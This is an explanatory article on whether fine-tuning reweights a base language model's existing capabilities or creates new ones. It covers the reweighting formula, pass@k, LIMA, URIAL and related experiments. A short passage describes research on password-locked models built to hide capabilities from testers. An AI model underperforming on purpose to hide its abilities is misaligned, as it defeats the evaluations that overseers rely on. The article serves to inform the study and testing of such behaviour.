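# Does fine-tuning reweight a language model's existing capabilities or create new ones?

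## What is the difference between eliciting a capability and creating one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train the network, adjusting its billions of weights until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model. They or others can then fine-tune it by adjusting those weights further, on far less data and for a narrower purpose. Each fine-tuned model is a derivative of the base model.

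A fine-tuned model usually beats its base model at the task it was fine-tuned for, and the gain could come from elicitation or creation. In elicitation, the base model could already do the task, but only rarely or under an odd prompt, and fine-tuning made the behaviour reliable. In creation, which some papers call teaching, the base model had no practical way of reaching the behaviour, and fine-tuning supplied one. The difference matters to anyone who tests a base model for dangerous abilities, because strangers can go on fine-tuning public weights long after the test. If fine-tuning only elicits capabilities, a thorough enough test of the base model also covers its fine-tuned versions.

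Pre-training is a much larger phase than fine-tuning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and timings for every training stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the model with 32 billion weights, pre-training on about 5.5 trillion tokens and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. All the fine-tuning took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings. This difference suggests that fine-tuning elicits capabilities rather than creating them, but that is only a first guess. The phases also overlap, because the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of the base model's training data. Some of what seems to come from fine-tuning had therefore happened before fine-tuning began.

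### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability it gives to each token of those answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the effect of SFT and later training stages by comparing the base model Llama 3.1 405B with Tülu 3 405B, which was built from it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a web page might. Tülu 3 names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models produce the correct name, but only Tülu 3 responds as if the text were a question.

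*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence for preference training. A model that has been through SFT writes pairs of answers, people mark the better answer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper's own method, DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.

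Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a common version. The model samples several answers to a problem, and a program compares each one with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the equal scores provide no training signal, so the procedure drops the problem from that step.

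LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and, for each large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to that matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) informally defines what it means for a model to "already" have a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French, telling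 the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

When a model possesses a capability but the people testing it don't know the prompt that brings it out, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability hidden. (They went on to build models that hide capabilities by design, behind a password.)

Under the two definitions, it is much easier to show that a capability is present than that it is absent. One good prompt proves that it is present, but proving that it is absent would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of, and a failed test rules out only the prompts it used. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case. Language models did poorly on several tasks in BigBench, a large collection of tests, until later researchers asked the models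 to write out their reasoning before answering. Scores then rose sharply on all of those tasks, without any change to the models' weights.

A model can have a capability that no ordinary input elicits. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for the combination missing from the training data, a small blue circle. Well before the generators produced one on request, the researchers could get one by intervening directly on the network's internal representations. These are toy image models, so the experiment doesn't show how common such hidden capabilities are in language models. It does show that a low score may not mean a capability is absent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent capability and an absent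 one can start from the same score.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possessing a capability excludes anything fine-tuning could easily bring out. This suits a model that outsiders can only prompt through a company's interface, but not a model with public weights, which outsiders can also fine-tune. They also treat very large fine-tuning runs separately because these can teach a model something new. A base model might therefore fail under every reasonable prompt but succeed after training on a few examples. Looking at how training changes the probabilities of whole answers helps classify such cases.

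### The reweighting formula

Much of the argument that fine-tuning only elicits goes back to a short piece of mathematics. Take one prompt x. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, q(y|x) for the probability after fine-tuning, and R(x,y) for the reward that the answer earns. Training should raise the average reward, but developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the output fluent and varied. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] over answers drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one found unlikely. A number β sets its price. The task is then to choose q so as to maximise

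Σ q(y|x) R(x,y) − β Σ q(y|x) log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)],

where the sums run over all answers and the probabilities q(y|x) must add up to 1.

To solve it, add a multiplier λ for that last condition, differentiate with respect to the probability of a single answer, and set the result to zero:

R(x,y) − β(log[q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Everything in this line that does not depend on y is a constant, so rearranging gives

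log q(y|x) = log p₀(y|x) + R(x,y)/β + constant.

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave in q, so this is its only maximum.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers largely rediscovered. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers preference training and RLVR, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

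The formula multiplies each answer's probability under p₀ by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with probability zero under p₀ stays at zero, whatever its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. When rewards run from 0 to 1, an answer's odds against another can improve by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. The factor is then exp(10), about 22,000. If the base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001, the new probability is

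0.001 × 22,026 / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) ≈ 0.96.

A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts now succeeds 96 times in 100. If the starting probability is one in a billion, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 0.002%, which is too low to notice.

A tester could have told these two cases apart before training by sampling many answers from the model. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

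| Base model's chance of a correct answer | pass@1000 of the base model | Chance after reweighting, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 63% | about 96% |
| 1 in 22,000 | about 4% | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about one in a million | about 0.002% |

### Where the formula stops applying

The figures in that table depend on β. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for a summarisation task, the factor is only about 7, and the one-in-a-thousand answer would rise to at most 0.7%. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports RLVR on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.001. That makes the factor exp(1000), a number with more than 400 digits, so the penalty puts no practical limit on how much more likely an answer can become. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL term from their RLVR stage. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues show, the optimum puts all its probability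 on the answers with the highest reward, however rare they were to begin with.

So for much present-day RLVR the formula is an idealisation, and the binding limit is sampling, because the model learns from its own attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, a one-in-a-thousand solution turns up in about 1.6% of groups, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. A one-in-a-billion solution would turn up once in some 60 million groups. The practical conclusion about the two answers is the same as in the table, but for a different reason. The reward for the rare answer might be large enough, but the model almost never produces that answer, so training has no chance to reinforce it.

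Two features of real training could loosen even this limit. First, developers can take the fine-tuned model as the new reference and repeat the process. The factors then multiply, so two ideal rounds at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to about 33%, although actual training would still have to sample the answer at least once. The second feature, which matters more, is that a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, whereas the derivation handles each prompt separately and lets q be any distribution. Practice on easy problems can therefore shift the odds on a hard problem that the model has never solved, but we can't tell from the algebra whether the shift would be large or negligible.

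SFT needs no successful samples from the model, because the demonstrations supply the answers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, still apply the same formula to it. They show that the reweighted base model equals the distribution of the demonstrations when the reward is β log[p_demo(y|x)/p₀(y|x)], where p_demo is the probability of an answer among the demonstrations and p₀ is its probability under the base model. This is correct, but such a reward exists for any demonstrations as long as p₀ is never zero. Any fine-tuned model then counts as a reweighting of its base model, so the formula cannot help decide whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or created one.

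### Accessible support

The probability p₀ is never exactly zero. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a function called the softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, so a language model's support is, for practical purposes, every string. Even an untrained network with random weights gives positive probability to a correct proof of any provable theorem. If being in the support were enough for a capability to count as already present, neither pre-training nor fine-tuning could ever create one.

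Li and Liu replace this with accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Fine-tuning elicits a capability when it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creates one when it enlarges the set. This distinction is separate from the choice of training method. SFT on a stronger model's solutions may add behaviour that the base model had no realistic chance of producing, while RLVR may only select from behaviours the model already produced.

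They divide the territory into four regimes:

1. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling and training stabilises it. Answer formats, tone and much instruction-following can fall here, and SFT and preference training may then have similar effects.
2. In tail reweighting, a single attempt almost never succeeds but a large batch of attempts contains successes. The one-in-a-thousand answer is a case of this. Benchmark scores can leap from near zero to near perfect although the model's reach has not grown, which is why Li and Liu think this regime especially easy to mistake for creation.
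3. In barrier-crossing discovery, success lies at the end of a long run of individually unlikely steps, and ordinary sampling loses the thread before it gets there. Something has to change how attempts come about: search that keeps promising partial solutions, a checker for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information.
4. In the unsupported regime, neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts ever touch the behaviour, so SFT has nothing to copy and RLVR nothing to reward. (Li and Liu define this as a probability of exactly zero, which by their own account of the softmax a language model hardly ever gives. It makes more sense as a limiting case.)

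Their paper argues for a vocabulary and runs no experiments, but the vocabulary affects how experiments should be designed. To show that a gain came from the tail of the base model's distribution, researchers have to sample the base model heavily and find the behaviour there. To show that reinforcement learning adds something beyond selection, the fair comparison is with SFT on samples that a checker has already filtered. A comparison with SFT on ordinary demonstrations confounds the training method with the supply of good answers.

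The boundary between the second and third regimes moves with the budget. Suppose a solution takes nine steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. Sampling whole solutions succeeds once in a billion attempts. If a program checks each step and the model retries only the wrong ones, each step takes about ten tries and the whole solution takes about ninety. Suppose a developer then trains the model on solutions found this way. Against a budget of 1,000 whole answers, the training has created a capability, because the base model would almost certainly have produced no correct solution. But if the budget includes step-by-step search, the training has not created one, because the base model could already reach the solution in about ninety tries. A claim that training created a capability is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a budget.

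Li and Liu accept this relativity and say that accessible support has no unique estimator. Their budgets include training as well as sampling, so any capability that a given amount of training can bring out is, by definition, accessible under a budget that allows that much training. Under a large enough budget, all creation therefore counts as elicitation. The distinction is useful only if the base model's budget is fixed first, at a level that the fine-tuning in question might exceed.

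### Three things that "capability ceiling" can mean

A model's "capability ceiling" is the best performance it can reach within a stated budget of prompting, sampling and fine-tuning, but writers use the term for at least three different measurements.

The easiest way to estimate what a model can already do is to take the best score that any prompt has achieved. This score is a lower bound, because a better prompt can raise it without any training, as happened on BigBench.

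Another definition of a model's existing capabilities is the set of problems it solves at least once in many samples, measured by pass@k for a large k. This definition is the one at issue in the dispute over whether RLVR enables a base model to solve new problems or only makes its existing solutions more likely. It includes problems that the model solves too rarely for a single attempt to show, but it also includes lucky guesses. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options reaches a pass@16 of 99%, so the measure is meaningful only where a correct answer is hard to reach by chance. Users also can't benefit from this performance unless they have some way of picking the one good answer out of a thousand.

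The remaining definition of a model's capability is its best score after a limited amount of fine-tuning, with the limit stated in examples, computing time or both. This definition comes closest to what developers who build derivative models can achieve, and it is the most sensitive to the choice of demonstrations, checker and number of training steps.

The three measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each problem in a benchmark, and no prompt improves on that. The best prompted score is 0.1%, the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts is about 63%, and the score after ideal reweighting at β = 0.1 is about 96%. A fine-tuned model could therefore score 90%, well above the first two figures, without being able to do anything the base model could not.

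## How little does it take to turn a base model into an assistant?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and got an assistant whose answers people often rated as highly as those of commercial products. They took this as evidence for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for the fine-tuning that produces an assistant, teaches the model which style and format to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to teach this.

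The hypothesis combines a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that a little fine-tuning makes a base model answer questions helpfully and in a suitable format. The strong claim is that practically all capability comes from pre-training, so fine-tuning can only bring out what is already there. Neither claim implies the other. Fine-tuning on other data could create new capabilities even if assistant style takes little fine-tuning, and a capability that comes entirely from pre-training could still take a million examples to bring out.

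### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 tasks from an existing instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves. They wanted varied questions but answers in one consistent voice. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length, and dropped any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers.

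The test used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the paper's authors. The two groups had been in contact, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than a stranger's would. Crowd workers saw two answers to each prompt and chose the better one, or neither. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's (an older OpenAI model) in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases.

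The comparisons with commercial products also mix two differences, because each product had its own base model as well as its own fine-tuning. The comparison with Alpaca holds the base model fixed. The team fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which other researchers had generated automatically, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully prepared examples.

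The researchers then varied the data for a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 diverse Stack Exchange examples gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality raised the grade by about half a point, but increasing the number of examples 16-fold did not improve it.

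The most striking evidence for the strong claim comes from conversation. None of the 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in ten live conversations LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training data and fine-tuned again, the model failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are very few for learning conversation from scratch, so fine-tuning more likely drew out an ability the model already had, although ten conversations are a small test.

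### Which tokens does fine-tuning change?

If fine-tuning mainly changes style, a base model and its fine-tuned version should agree on most of the words that carry content. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this token by token. The fine-tuned model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen.

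Across 1,000 questions, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7b was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Tokens outside the top three, which Lin and colleagues call shifted, made up less than 8% in all three pairs of models they compared. Most of the common shifted tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot", and they came early in the answer. In one example about dog breeds, the key word "Chihuahua" was the base model's first choice, and starting the answer with "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to make the base model write the rest.

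One limitation of the method is that it gives the base model the fine-tuned model's words up to each point, so it tests whether the base model would continue a good answer, not whether it would write one. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, 12 of them are shifted, and the base model gives each of those 12 a probability of 5%. The chance that it makes all 12 choices is less than one in a quadrillion. This low probability doesn't show that the base model lacks the capability, because it might still give the same information in other words. Testing that requires letting the base model write whole answers on its own.

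### A prompt in place of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions for an assistant and three sample questions answered in a friendly, well-organised style. Their method, URIAL, leaves the model's weights unchanged. They gave 1,000 varied questions to base models with this prompt and to fine-tuned models without it, and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the answers from 1 to 5.

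Prompted with three sample answers, the base Mistral-7b averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 when prompted and 4.67 when fine-tuned. The weaker Llama-2-7b scored 4.33 when prompted, slightly below its chat version's 4.47 but well above the 2.90 it scored with a plain template and no examples. Three sample answers cannot contain the facts for 1,000 unrelated questions, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, these base models already possessed whatever the test measured. Lin and colleagues add that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need fine-tuning.

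The result held up less well when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a test with a follow-up question after each answer and scores up to 10. The official fine-tuned model averaged higher than the prompted base model in every pair, often by a wide margin. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with the prompt, and the released GPT-4 scored 8.99.

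Much of that gap came from the follow-up questions, on which the base version of GPT-4 scored 5.04 and the released model 9.03. On the opening questions, they scored 7.96 and 8.96. The URIAL prompt contains no follow-up questions, and when Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The prompt therefore caused part of the gap. Adding more examples did not close the rest, as scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

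Zhao and colleagues also found that much of the prompt's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled tokens. With no randomness and a penalty on repeated words, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions without any examples. The URIAL prompt raised this only to 7.00. The fine-tuned version did well under almost any sampling settings, but the base model only under some. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model more reliable, as one would expect if it elicits existing capabilities.

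### Why preference judgements cannot settle the question

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people or other language models rating which answer looks better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how badly such ratings can mislead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, though the paper calls its version imitation.

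Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with known correct answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models never did better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model helped, while adding more imitation data did not.

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one case the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same confident format as ChatGPT, but almost everything in the explanation was false.

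This paper's results fit the strong claim well, although people often cite it against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of a model's capabilities. They reject the hope that a weak base model can catch up cheaply by copying a strong one. In one exception, training the 7-billion-weight model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised its score on a similar test, Natural Questions, from 17 to 22, while ChatGPT scored 31. The experiment doesn't show whether the model gained new facts or only became better at recalling old ones in the required format.

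Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) directly compared preference with accuracy in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) or SubQA (questions that require combining two facts). GPT-4o then judged which model's answers were better, using LIMA's instructions for judges.

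| Training data | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: preferred | SubQA: correct | SubQA: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 examples of the task | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got about a third as many problems right as the other. On SubQA, the preferred model was also the more accurate one. Telling whether preferences match accuracy therefore requires measuring both.

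LIMA's comparisons have another problem that better judges would not fix. Many of the prompts ask for advice, explanations or creative writing, and a test that never requires a difficult proof can't show that a model is unable to write one. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests. This is a serious gap for the strong claim, but it matters little for the weak claim, because people's opinion of a style is a fair measure of style.

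### When more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a few examples are enough for tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and two-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but within the range they tested, accuracy did not level off early the way LIMA's ratings did.

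To see what was improving, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell quickly and had mostly levelled off after 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors went on falling up to the full training set, which for mathematics had 7,500 examples. This fits the weak claim, since 100 examples were enough for the style, but it contradicts the corollary that Zhou and colleagues drew for fine-tuning in general. (Raghavendra and colleagues also report that total errors correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. For mathematics the two r² values are 0.98 and 0.93, and with only four sizes of training set per model that difference means little.)

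Raghavendra and colleagues think the results also count against the strong claim, but elicitation would raise accuracy too, because reweighting can turn a rare success into a reliable one. Ruling this out would require sampling the base model many times on the problems that only the fine-tuned model gets right. They leave both explanations open when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They also report that the curves for different base models never crossed, so whichever base model was better at a task stayed better after fine-tuning.

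Their other experiment gave models knowledge that pre-training could not have supplied. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff date for Llama-3 8B's training data, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. One direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the matching two-step question asks who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version they had first fine-tuned on older two-step questions. The models received the news either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

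| How the model got the news | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Reasoning-tuned: direct | Reasoning-tuned: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event given in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The direct scores after fine-tuning partly reflect memorisation, because the training data contained those questions. The two-step scores are more informative because the model had not seen those questions. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, and it could only have learned the facts it needed from fine-tuning. So the strong claim is false if it means that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge, although a hundred news items are a small addition.

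The advantage of the reasoning-tuned model is harder to interpret. When both models had the event in the prompt, the reasoning-tuned model answered 71% of the two-step questions and the base model answered 34%. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on LIMA's general examples instead, it reached 48%. Ordinary assistant training could therefore produce more than a third of the improvement. The rest could be a new ability to combine facts or an existing one that the specialised examples made reliable.

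### Changing only the output layer

In the experiments so far, researchers judged from a model's answers whether a change was superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, made a superficial change on purpose and measured how much it achieved. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix, the output layer, turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues adjusted only this matrix in the base model Llama 2, until the model's next-token probabilities came as close as possible to those of Llama 2's chat version.

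The adjustment can only change which token the network picks at the end, not how it processes a given piece of text. In the table below, a lower toxicity score is better, and the truthfulness column gives the share of answers on the TruthfulQA test that were both true and informative.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Toxicity score | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 34% |
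| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 66% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 0.00 | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 23% |
| Base with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 55% |
| Chat version | 32.4% | 0.00 | 71% |

The new output layer was enough to remove all toxic answers, and it had the same effect on a test of harmful requests. In mathematics, it recovered 58% of the improvement on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour is largely superficial but that reasoning depends on something deeper. Safety behaviour reflects what a model tends to do more than what it can do, so the mathematics result is the relevant one for capability.

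The results in that column support elicitation. The processing layers were the same as in the base model, yet the smaller model's score nearly quadrupled. One reason is that the first few words of an answer influence the rest. With the new output layer, the model began one answer with "To find the total cost" and then worked through the problem step by step, whereas the base model had immediately added up the wrong numbers.

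The same answer shows the method's limit. The base model correctly worked out that three boxes of pastries cost $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. For the first digit of the total, the base model ranked 8 as most likely, while the chat version ranked 6 highest. A token count like that of Lin and colleagues would treat this as one shifted token among many unshifted ones, but it decides whether the answer is correct. Two models can therefore differ greatly in capability even when only a small share of tokens shift.

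The remaining 42% of the improvement required changes inside the network, but those changes could have strengthened a method of calculation that the base model used only occasionally, rather than created a new one. The experiment therefore puts only a lower bound on how much of the gain was elicitation.

### The hypothesis since 2025

By 2025 few people defended the hypothesis in LIMA's original form. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on fine-tuning open models, set out a revised version in the Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). In his account, fine-tuning extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics, and often gain more from those improvements than from a change of chassis.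 His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score his team raised from 35 to 48 while keeping most of the pre-training the same.

Lambert nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style and its scores on chat benchmarks, but that the gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. Fine-tuning on other data can have much deeper effects. A base model trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores rise on a range of reasoning tests. Lambert keeps the strong claim that the capability was mostly there before fine-tuning, but rejects the idea that a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. He has the same reservations about *LIMO*, a later paper that extended the less-is-more argument to reasoning.

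Lambert also considers the opposing view, that fine-tuning teaches specific skills. The best evidence for it comes from very large training sets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, where scores kept rising up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came near the start, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives better results than millions of worked solutions. Neither point is decisive, since most learning curves flatten, including those of people learning something new, and a method can need few problems because it makes many attempts at each.

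Lambert accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to the skill in pre-training. This is a sensible working assumption for a developer choosing a training method, who would only waste some effort if it were wrong. A tester who wants to know what others could turn a base model into can't rely on it in the same way, because the cases where it fails are the ones that matter to the tester.

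Lambert also defines post-training unusually broadly. He includes mid-training, the stage near the end of pre-training when developers train the model on especially high-quality text. That stage can add knowledge, so some of what he counts as elicitation may not be elicitation in the sense used here. The publisher Manning describes his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback as taking the same elicitation view, that base models already contain a lot of knowledge and capability, and post-training helps to extract and shape it.

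*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a different defence of the hypothesis. It argues that the critics attacked a claim that had never been made precise, and that Raghavendra and Lambert both relied on undefined terms. It restates the hypothesis in terms of the shortest program that reaches a target score.

Base models have also changed since the LIMA and URIAL experiments, which used models from 2023, when pre-training data was mostly ordinary text. Lambert notes in lecture slides that newer base models are more flexible because of mid-training and better data mixtures, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in their data mixture. It should now take even less to turn a base model into an assistant. But the strong claim has become harder to test, because developers have moved some of what used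 to be fine-tuning into pre-training.

Researchers have since claimed that very little data is enough for reinforcement learning too, and even that a single training example can match a whole dataset. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these claims on different models and tasks in *Mirage or Method?*. Many of the surprising results appeared only where the model was already well suited to the task. In harder settings the same techniques achieved little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked. Success with a handful of examples is therefore good evidence that the model already had or nearly had the capability. Needing thousands of examples is much weaker evidence that a capability is new, because an existing one may also be slow to bring out.

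## How much information does fine-tuning add to a model?

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much information fine-tuning adds, because an example can be one word or a ten-page proof, and later examples may repeat earlier ones. Several groups have therefore tried to measure the added information in bits. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a one-in-a-thousand outcome carries about 10. A few thousand bits is only about a paragraph of plain text. If adding that much information is enough to make a model pass a test it used to fail, most of what the test requires was probably in the model already.

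### The shortest program that does the task

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues) defines the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. For example, a program written from scratch to score 90% on grade-school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to parse English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a language model's weights, and their length isn't counted, it might need little more than a few lines to load the model and pass it the question.

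C(T_δ) is the complexity of task T at score δ, and C(T_δ | θ) is its complexity when the program can use the weights θ. The difference is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many tasks that are complex without the model, a short program is enough once it can use a pre-trained model.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any working program gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the bits in a Python script and any data or weights stored with it, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

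The programs are of three kinds. The first stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when the program runs. Arithmetic coding compresses the examples using the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. The program decompresses one batch, trains on it, and uses the improved model to decompress the next. The second kind stores the trained weights of a LoRA and adds them to the model. The third stores a compressed prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains worked examples, with or without a description of the task.

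The tests used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. Most tests started from the end of the first pre-training stage, before the Olmo team mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. Starting there avoids much of the overlap between pre-training and fine-tuning.

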